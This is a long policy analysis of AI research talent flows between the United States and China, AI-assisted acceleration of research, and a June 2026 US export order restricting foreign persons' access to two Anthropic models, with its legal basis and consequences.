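Long waits for vetting would probably hurt an American AI lab, because more than a third of the leading AI researchers who work in the United States took their first degree in China. But the older cases may be a poor guide to the effect of losing these researchers, because China now keeps most of the researchers it trains, a lab needs enormous numbers of chips as well as good ideas, and AI systems have begun to do part of the research.

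### Where the leading researchers work

The fullest count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. It covers the 25,677 researchers whose papers NeurIPS, one of the top machine-learning conferences, accepted in 2025. With the help of AI tools, Ma and Yang traced the education and workplace of 10,280 of them, using the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for country of origin. They kept the approach described in *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* by MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank that made the same count for 2019 and 2022.

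In 2025, 41 per cent of the authors traced in the new study worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. The table adds 2019 figures from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and some figures from the new study that the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported. "Chinese graduates" are people with a first degree from China, and the last two rows are shares of that group alone.

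| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Authors with a first degree from the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese graduates working in the United States | 56% | 32% | 21% |
| Chinese graduates working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

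The figures are approximate. The 2019 sample had only 675 authors, and Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 workplace shares at 42 per cent for the United States and 28 per cent for China.

The American share fell mainly because the field grew faster elsewhere. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. If the samples are representative, the number of authors working in the United States doubled over the next three years, from about 4,400 to 8,800, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400.

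The United States also came to rely more on Chinese graduates, even though a smaller share of them went there. They made up about 32 per cent of its authors in 2022 and 36 per cent in 2025, slightly more than people with American first degrees. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a Spanish version of an article in The Economist, gives a similar result from an independent count, based on a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference. About 35 per cent of the authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, and as many had an American one.

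The Carnegie Endowment study also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures compare where authors work with where they took their first degree, regardless of when they moved. The American gain is the 2,300 authors who work in the United States with a first degree from elsewhere, minus the 155 who work elsewhere with a first degree from the United States. Someone who arrived for a doctorate in 2005 counts as a gain in 2025, so the totals would stay high for years after new arrivals stopped. They therefore don't contradict the claim in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* that migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped 89 per cent since 2017.

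A more serious weakness of the sample is that Ma and Yang could trace only authors who keep structured profiles of their education and jobs, and these over-represent universities. According to Hindustan Times, they think this doesn't change the direction of the results for China and the United States. They may be right, since American employers would need about 19 per cent more authors in the sample to match Chinese employers. But the companies that train the best models also keep much of their work secret, so their staff are easy to miss. The study ranks KAIST, a South Korean university, third among institutions and Google seventh, which doesn't reflect the models they build.

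### Who stays and who goes back

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were then at American institutions. Six years later, after the prosecutions, visa delays and pandemic, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. Because this group is small, the true retention rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 93 per cent, but even at the low end a large majority stayed.

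Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The other six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts.

The largest change has been among people who never came to the United States, whom this group leaves out. If Chinese graduates had gone there at the 2022 rate, the country would have had about 620 more authors in the 2025 sample and would still lead China, by roughly 40 per cent to 35.

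It is hard to say how much of this is due to American restrictions. The likely causes, according to the Carnegie Endowment study, are better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. The share of Chinese graduates working in China rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, when the United States began refusing visas to some of those students and the pandemic closed borders. It rose by another 12 points by 2025, as China's AI industry boomed. Ma said in an interview that pay in China had come quite close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

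Of the ten who went back, two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. The best known is Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China. It has since raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups build on its Kimi models, which anyone can download.

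Yang's return to China resembles Qian Xuesen's, but as far as the record shows, nobody drove Yang out of the United States. His return also mattered less to China, which would have had strong AI companies without him. Alibaba and DeepSeek were both producing models that competed with Moonshot's, whereas Chinese rocketry had hardly started when Qian joined it.

Chinese companies also recruit openly in America. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes booths at NeurIPS where companies such as Ant Group and Kuaishou looked for people willing to return. It also mentions Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. A doctoral student in Texas guessed that 30 per cent of the AI researchers around them go back. That is one student's impression, but it concerns a younger group than the 100, and younger people with fewer ties may well return more often.

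### Where DeepSeek's staff trained

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, shows how far a lab can get with people trained mostly in China. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a database of research publications, and found institutions for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had been affiliated with an American one, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

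In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers, covering seven papers and 356 authors. The result barely changed. Of the 271 authors with known institutions, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

The American institutions in the underlying records include some odd entries, such as Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a cancer centre in Houston. The hospital appears as a current employer of someone who had just written a paper for DeepSeek. The database has probably merged different people with the same name.

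The update gives another reason to doubt the figures. Thirty-one people wrote all of the first five papers, and 31 wrote all seven, so these should be the same people. Yet 14 of them were listed as having purely Chinese careers in the first study and only ten in the second. Four people working for a company in Hangzhou are unlikely to have acquired foreign careers within a year.

Mistakes like these add foreign institutions to the records of people who never left, so the home-grown share is probably higher than 55 per cent. However, someone who studied abroad without publishing there would look home-grown, which would inflate the measured share. The Hoover Institution reports that authors with American experience are the most accomplished in the pool, with an average of 4,108 citations. Merged records may account for some of that, because they count two people's papers as one person's.

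The update's sample included only people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so a Chinese researcher who trained at Stanford and then joined Google had almost no chance of being in it. Of those in the sample who had moved between countries, 70 per cent ended up in China, and the update treats this as an American failure to keep talent. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of 87 out of 100 is a much better guide to how many stay in America.

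The DeepSeek studies show that China no longer needs returnees the way it needed Qian. Hundreds of people in China probably know what a returning doctoral student knows. Far fewer know how to run a training job on the largest clusters of advanced chips, because only a handful of companies, mostly American, own such clusters. So *d* in the formula, the rival's gain from displaced people, probably depends mostly on a small number of senior staff at frontier labs.

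### Inside the American labs

Much less is known about the staff of the companies. La Nación reports that when Meta set up its "superintelligence" lab in June 2025, a leaked list showed that half the researchers came from China. The Economist examined 483 people who contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That group included people in marketing, design and management, so the share among researchers is probably higher.

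Neither figure comes from a company's own staff records, and neither measures citizenship. A person with a degree from Tsinghua may hold a work visa, a green card or an American passport. The deemed-export rule applies only to visa holders, so the share of Chinese graduates at a lab is a poor guide to how many people a given rule would remove. Companies know their employees' immigration status because they have to check everyone's right to work. To estimate the losses from a ban, a government would need companies' figures by immigration status and type of job.

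The 87 researchers who stayed had all been in the country for at least six years, so many have probably become permanent residents or citizens. A ban that exempted green-card holders, as the one at the weapons laboratories does, would probably remove mostly recent arrivals. The senators who want a complete ban seem to want to exclude a much wider group.

If a rule removed every Chinese graduate, the United States could not quickly replace them with people of the same standing. Chinese graduates account for about 1,250 of the authors in the 2025 sample. Only about 2,000 authors in it took a first degree outside China and now work outside both the United States and China. American employers would have to recruit more than 60 per cent of that group to replace the Chinese graduates.

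AI companies could also hire people who narrowly missed getting a paper into the conference, some of whom would be just as good. But unlike American mathematics departments in the 1990s, these companies are still expanding, and they already compete fiercely for the available researchers. Their situation is therefore closer to that of the émigré chemists, where newcomers added to the total.

### Chips, money and people

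The United States leads China in AI, though China would be ahead if the number of leading researchers decided the matter. The Carnegie Endowment study describes an American lab releasing a better model every few months and a Chinese lab following close behind. Sheehan and Zhuang say the United States has a major advantage in access to the most advanced chips, and its companies have more money to spend on them. This suggests that chips and money matter more than the number of researchers.

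The history of the atomic bomb suggests that leadership depends on money as well as foreign researchers. The race began when it did because of the ideas of a few refugees, and the United States finished first because of its funding.

The evidence from AI is also inconclusive. The Chinese share of authors grew quickly over the same years in which Chinese models caught up. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by The Next Web, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in mid-2023. The gap has probably narrowed less than these figures suggest, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. Chinese developers also copied American models through distillation. Even so, the trend is what one would expect if researchers mattered a good deal.

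Chips may even make good researchers more valuable. If a researcher finds a way to make computing 1 per cent more efficient, the idea is worth $100 million to a company that spends $10 billion on computing, but only $10 million to one that spends $1 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* reports that Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to hire experts from other companies. Meta, which already has many chips, would be unlikely to offer that much if chips were all it needed.

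A researcher also needs chips to test ideas. Someone who moves from an American lab to a Chinese one with a fifth of the computing power will probably discover less there, so the Chinese lab gains less from their future work than the American lab loses. But what they already know is just as useful in the new lab. A method that halves the cost of training halves it at either lab, and the Chinese lab benefits as soon as the researcher explains it. Shutting out an experienced researcher therefore does the most harm in the first months, when they share what they know. After that, the main loss is the work they would have done in America.

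### When AI does part of the research

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, based on 11 weeks of studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in a single year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that number.

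The estimate has weak points. METR's index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic's staff still mainly use the models as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

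Automation could make it easier to do without foreign researchers, because the people who remain can hand more work to AI. It could also make a few foreign researchers much harder to replace. Suppose a project spends half its time on writing code and running experiments, and half on deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, the project takes 55 per cent as long as before, and deciding what to try and interpreting the results take up 91 per cent of that time.

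A lab in this position could lose many programmers with little effect. Losing one of the three people with the best judgement about what to try would hurt it more than before, because nearly all the remaining time depends on them. So *m*, the share of lost work that others make up, rises for routine tasks and falls for this kind of judgement. A ban by nationality would remove both programmers and people with this judgement.

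Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity is different from the company's productivity. If the staff are even half right, something other than their individual output limits the company's pace. The limit might be, for example, a shortage of good judgement or of chips for experiments.

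A faster pace also changes the earlier comparison of losses and gains. In that invented example, exclusion slowed the home country by a tenth and had to stop 40 per cent of leakage to break even. If AI doubles the home country's pace and the rival gains no more from leaks than before, exclusion has to stop 73 per cent. If the leaks also become twice as valuable, it has to stop only 37 per cent.

The leaks may become more valuable. McCandlish said Anthropic had removed the details of what drives its speed-up partly because they might show others how to go faster. Any employee who knows those details can take them to another company. Stealing a model would also matter more, since a rival who copied one would get a research assistant as well as a product.

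### China's limits on its own researchers

China, meanwhile, has begun to restrict its AI researchers from leaving. In March 2025, the authorities advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. At about the same time, soon after DeepSeek released R1, its staff began handing over their passports. The Next Web reports that employers justify this by saying the work may expose staff to state or commercial secrets, and that it is often unclear whether the company or the government is making the rule.

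By May 2026 the Chinese government required leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, though some had previously only had to report their plans. Bloomberg's sources, cited by Tom's Hardware, said officials choose people for their importance to China's AI ambitions, regardless of rank or employer. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that in September the requirement began to cover some spouses and children, even for short trips. The requirement is not an outright ban, and unlike the exit bans in State Council Order No. 841, it applies to people who have broken no rule.

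The order also lets China bar citizens from leaving the country for six months to three years after they return from overseas if their illegal activity there endangers national security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026).

The limits can protect only what Chinese labs haven't already made public. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish papers about their models and let anyone download them. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, which would restrict this kind of sharing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models online. By contrast, the June 2026 American order cut off foreigners' access to two models.

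Beijing may care more about keeping AI researchers than about keeping their secrets. Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, for about $2 billion, and the Chinese government ordered it to undo the purchase. A company that offers $100 million bonuses could tempt many researchers away, so the travel limits may prevent some departures. They have probably prevented few so far, since 69 per cent of Chinese graduates in the 2025 sample already worked in China without being made to stay.

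China's travel limits also make it riskier for researchers to return. When Yang Zhilin went back, he could expect to keep visiting colleagues in America. A researcher who founds a company in Beijing today may need permission to travel abroad, even for a conference, and so may their family. Tom's Hardware suggests that this could discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, and lead ambitious engineers to leave early, before the government considers them important. If so, China's policy would help American labs keep their Chinese staff. The Carnegie Endowment figures can't yet show whether this is happening, because they cover authors from the 2025 conference and most of the limits date from 2026.

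## The June 2026 US order on foreign nationals and two AI models

While China was making it harder for its AI researchers to travel, the United States briefly barred foreign nationals from using two American AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was a version of Mythos 5, which the company offered only to vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security holes in software. Fable 5 had extra safeguards against misuse, but within days officials received a report of a way to bypass them.

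On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company received it at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign customers from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older models available.

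In a letter of 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He also exempted those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. But he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, without a licence, but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards.

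The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later in July, according to the National Law Review.

### The government's reason and the company's objection

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models but did not explain how, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. Officials had recently considered export controls over a similar worry, because a South Korean telecommunications company had access to Mythos. They dropped the idea when Anthropic withdrew that access, as Duncan reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026).

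Anthropic objected that the reported weakness was narrow, that rival models could do the same things, and that applying this standard to every company would stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this position. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had less at stake and was also critical. She called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim and pointed out that it kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence.

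The government's reason explains the order's worldwide reach better than its effect on staff. A ban on customers in China alone would have been easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in a third country. It is much harder to see how a British engineer working at Anthropic's offices would help Chinese military intelligence use Fable 5.

Lutnick's exemption suggests that he came to the same view, or at least that he did not think foreign staff were the main danger. The passages that Axios and Semafor quote contain no exception for Chinese citizens and do not require anyone to vet employees individually. He let a list of trusted employers decide which of their staff could use the model, rather than excluding people by nationality or screening them one by one. This approach relies heavily on how well each employer knows its staff.

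### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can privately tell one company that it needs a licence. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify the two provisions he relied on:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
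- The Export Administration Regulations let BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Nobody had used these provisions to control a whole AI model before. A rule the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 covered only a model's weights. The department had also never used a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

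The order also treated using a model as receiving an export. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but not the weights or source code. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

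The department's best reply is probably that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which involves laborious questioning. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule leaves out compiled object code, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn every answer into an export under the existing regulations, even if the threat is real.

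The government's legal case was strongest for the foreign employees who work directly with the weights, perhaps a few dozen people. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. The case was weakest for the hundreds of millions of customers outside the company.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond what the law allows. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on that argument.

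### Were permanent residents covered?

News reports and Anthropic's statement mostly referred to "foreign nationals", which in everyday speech includes green-card holders. Lutnick's letter used the legal term "foreign person", which excludes them. A rumour spread that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, could not use the company's own model. He holds a green card and was exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*.

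The wording of the order would have worked out as follows for four people:

- A Chinese citizen working in San Francisco on a visa needed a licence.
- A Chinese citizen working there with a green card did not.
- A British citizen on a work visa needed one, just like the first Chinese citizen.
- An American who opened Fable 5 on a business trip to London also seems to have needed one, because the order covered every destination outside the United States as well as every foreign person.

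Unlike the ban the senators wanted at the national laboratories, the order applied to citizens of allied countries but not to green-card holders.

Anthropic knows its employees' immigration status, so it could have applied the order to its staff person by person, though it could not do so for customers. In its statement, Anthropic did not say whether its American staff could keep using the models.

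### Losing a tool and a project at once

Frisch and Peierls lost access only to radar research and could work on something else. The order cut Anthropic's foreign researchers off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which some of them were building and many probably also used to write code and run experiments for other projects. It named only these two models, so foreign staff could presumably go on training a successor, but with help from weaker models.

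METR's later assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much this help speeds up research. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in pace, a researcher without AI help would work at 1.2 times the old pace instead of twice, a fall of 40 per cent. This is an upper limit on how much the order slowed each person, because the older models were still available.

If a third of a lab's research depended on foreign persons (an invented figure), permanently banning them from using AI would slow the lab by up to 13 per cent, even if no one left. At the earlier example's leakage rate of 0.3 months a month, the ban would have to stop 44 per cent of the leakage to offset this slowdown. It probably could not stop that much, because foreign staff would still learn the lab's techniques from their colleagues.

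The actual order lasted only 18 days for Fable 5, and for Mythos 5 it lasted 14 days for Anthropic's foreign staff. If a third of the company's research had slowed by 40 per cent for the full 18 days, Anthropic would have lost about two and a half days of progress. If that third had stopped entirely, it would have lost six. Anthropic also sent a senior technical team to Washington to negotiate, and losing those few people's time may have set the company back as much as the restriction did.

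Foreign staff could not avoid the order by applying for licences in the usual way, because the average wait was 62 days, more than three times as long as the order lasted.

### Reactions at OpenAI and elsewhere

The order alarmed other companies because officials had already considered a similar restriction for the whole industry. According to Just Security, citing The Information, officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models. Industry opposition kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in early June. Ten days after the White House published that executive order, Lutnick's letter imposed the same restriction on one company.

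According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that weekend. He said the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, and that it was still trying to work out what the order meant for everyone else.

Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought that a general policy of this kind could make it illegal to develop frontier AI, because so many foreigners work on it at every major lab. That seems too strong, since companies could apply for licences or move people to other work, but a lab that had to do either for a large part of its staff would slow down. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables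 Fable and Mythos AI models*).

There is no published evidence that the order caused a researcher to leave an American lab, a lab to change whom it hires, or a project to fail or run late. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the work it lost. Any slowdown from the interruption was not large enough to stop METR from finding rapid progress at the company in the autumn.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Few people change jobs or countries within 18 days, and the labs do not publish staff figures by immigration status. A student in Beijing who decided in June not to apply to an American doctoral programme would not appear in any count for years. The China Initiative also did much of its damage through fear, and researchers measured that effect only later, using surveys and funding records.

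Foreign governments and customers had more immediate reasons to react. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the order gave allies a reason to build their own models and poorer countries a reason to rely on ones they can download. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the traffic in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. That share had been growing for some time, so the order can't explain much of it, but foreigners had alternatives to US models, as they did with encryption in the 1990s.

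### Where the threat stands

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved institutions. The later agreement covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so BIS could send a similar letter about any other model. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had asked him on 18 June how the department decides which models to restrict, so that other developers would know what to expect.

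Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the bureau had not consulted other departments through the process it uses for licences, and did not have to. He also said companies now knew that it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process for sharing new models with the government, S&P Global (2026) reported. Companies are less free to decline that process if they risk having part of their staff barred from using their own models.

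Kessler expected more rules. The Commerce Department had planned to issue a new framework for AI exports by the end of September 2026, replacing the January 2025 rule on weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping that rule, but the National Law Review found that the rule was still in the regulations and had only gone unenforced, so officials could start enforcing it again without a new rule. Another plan, for an industry body that would regulate the labs, had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The GATE Act would not settle the matter either, because it covers the national laboratories, not private companies.

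The clearest recent threat came in October from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force. When asked, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Stan reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026) that he mentioned past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals using a technology. Michael also said the government had put Anthropic under export controls within two hours after the company refused to withdraw a model.

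Michael's reason differs from the one in Lutnick's letter. The work that foreign staff lose is an unwanted side effect if the aim is to keep technology away from foreign military intelligence, but it makes the threat effective if the aim is to make a company cooperate. The labs that rely most on foreign researchers then have the most to lose. His encryption example also weakens the case for this method, because those limits helped push the writing of important security software abroad.
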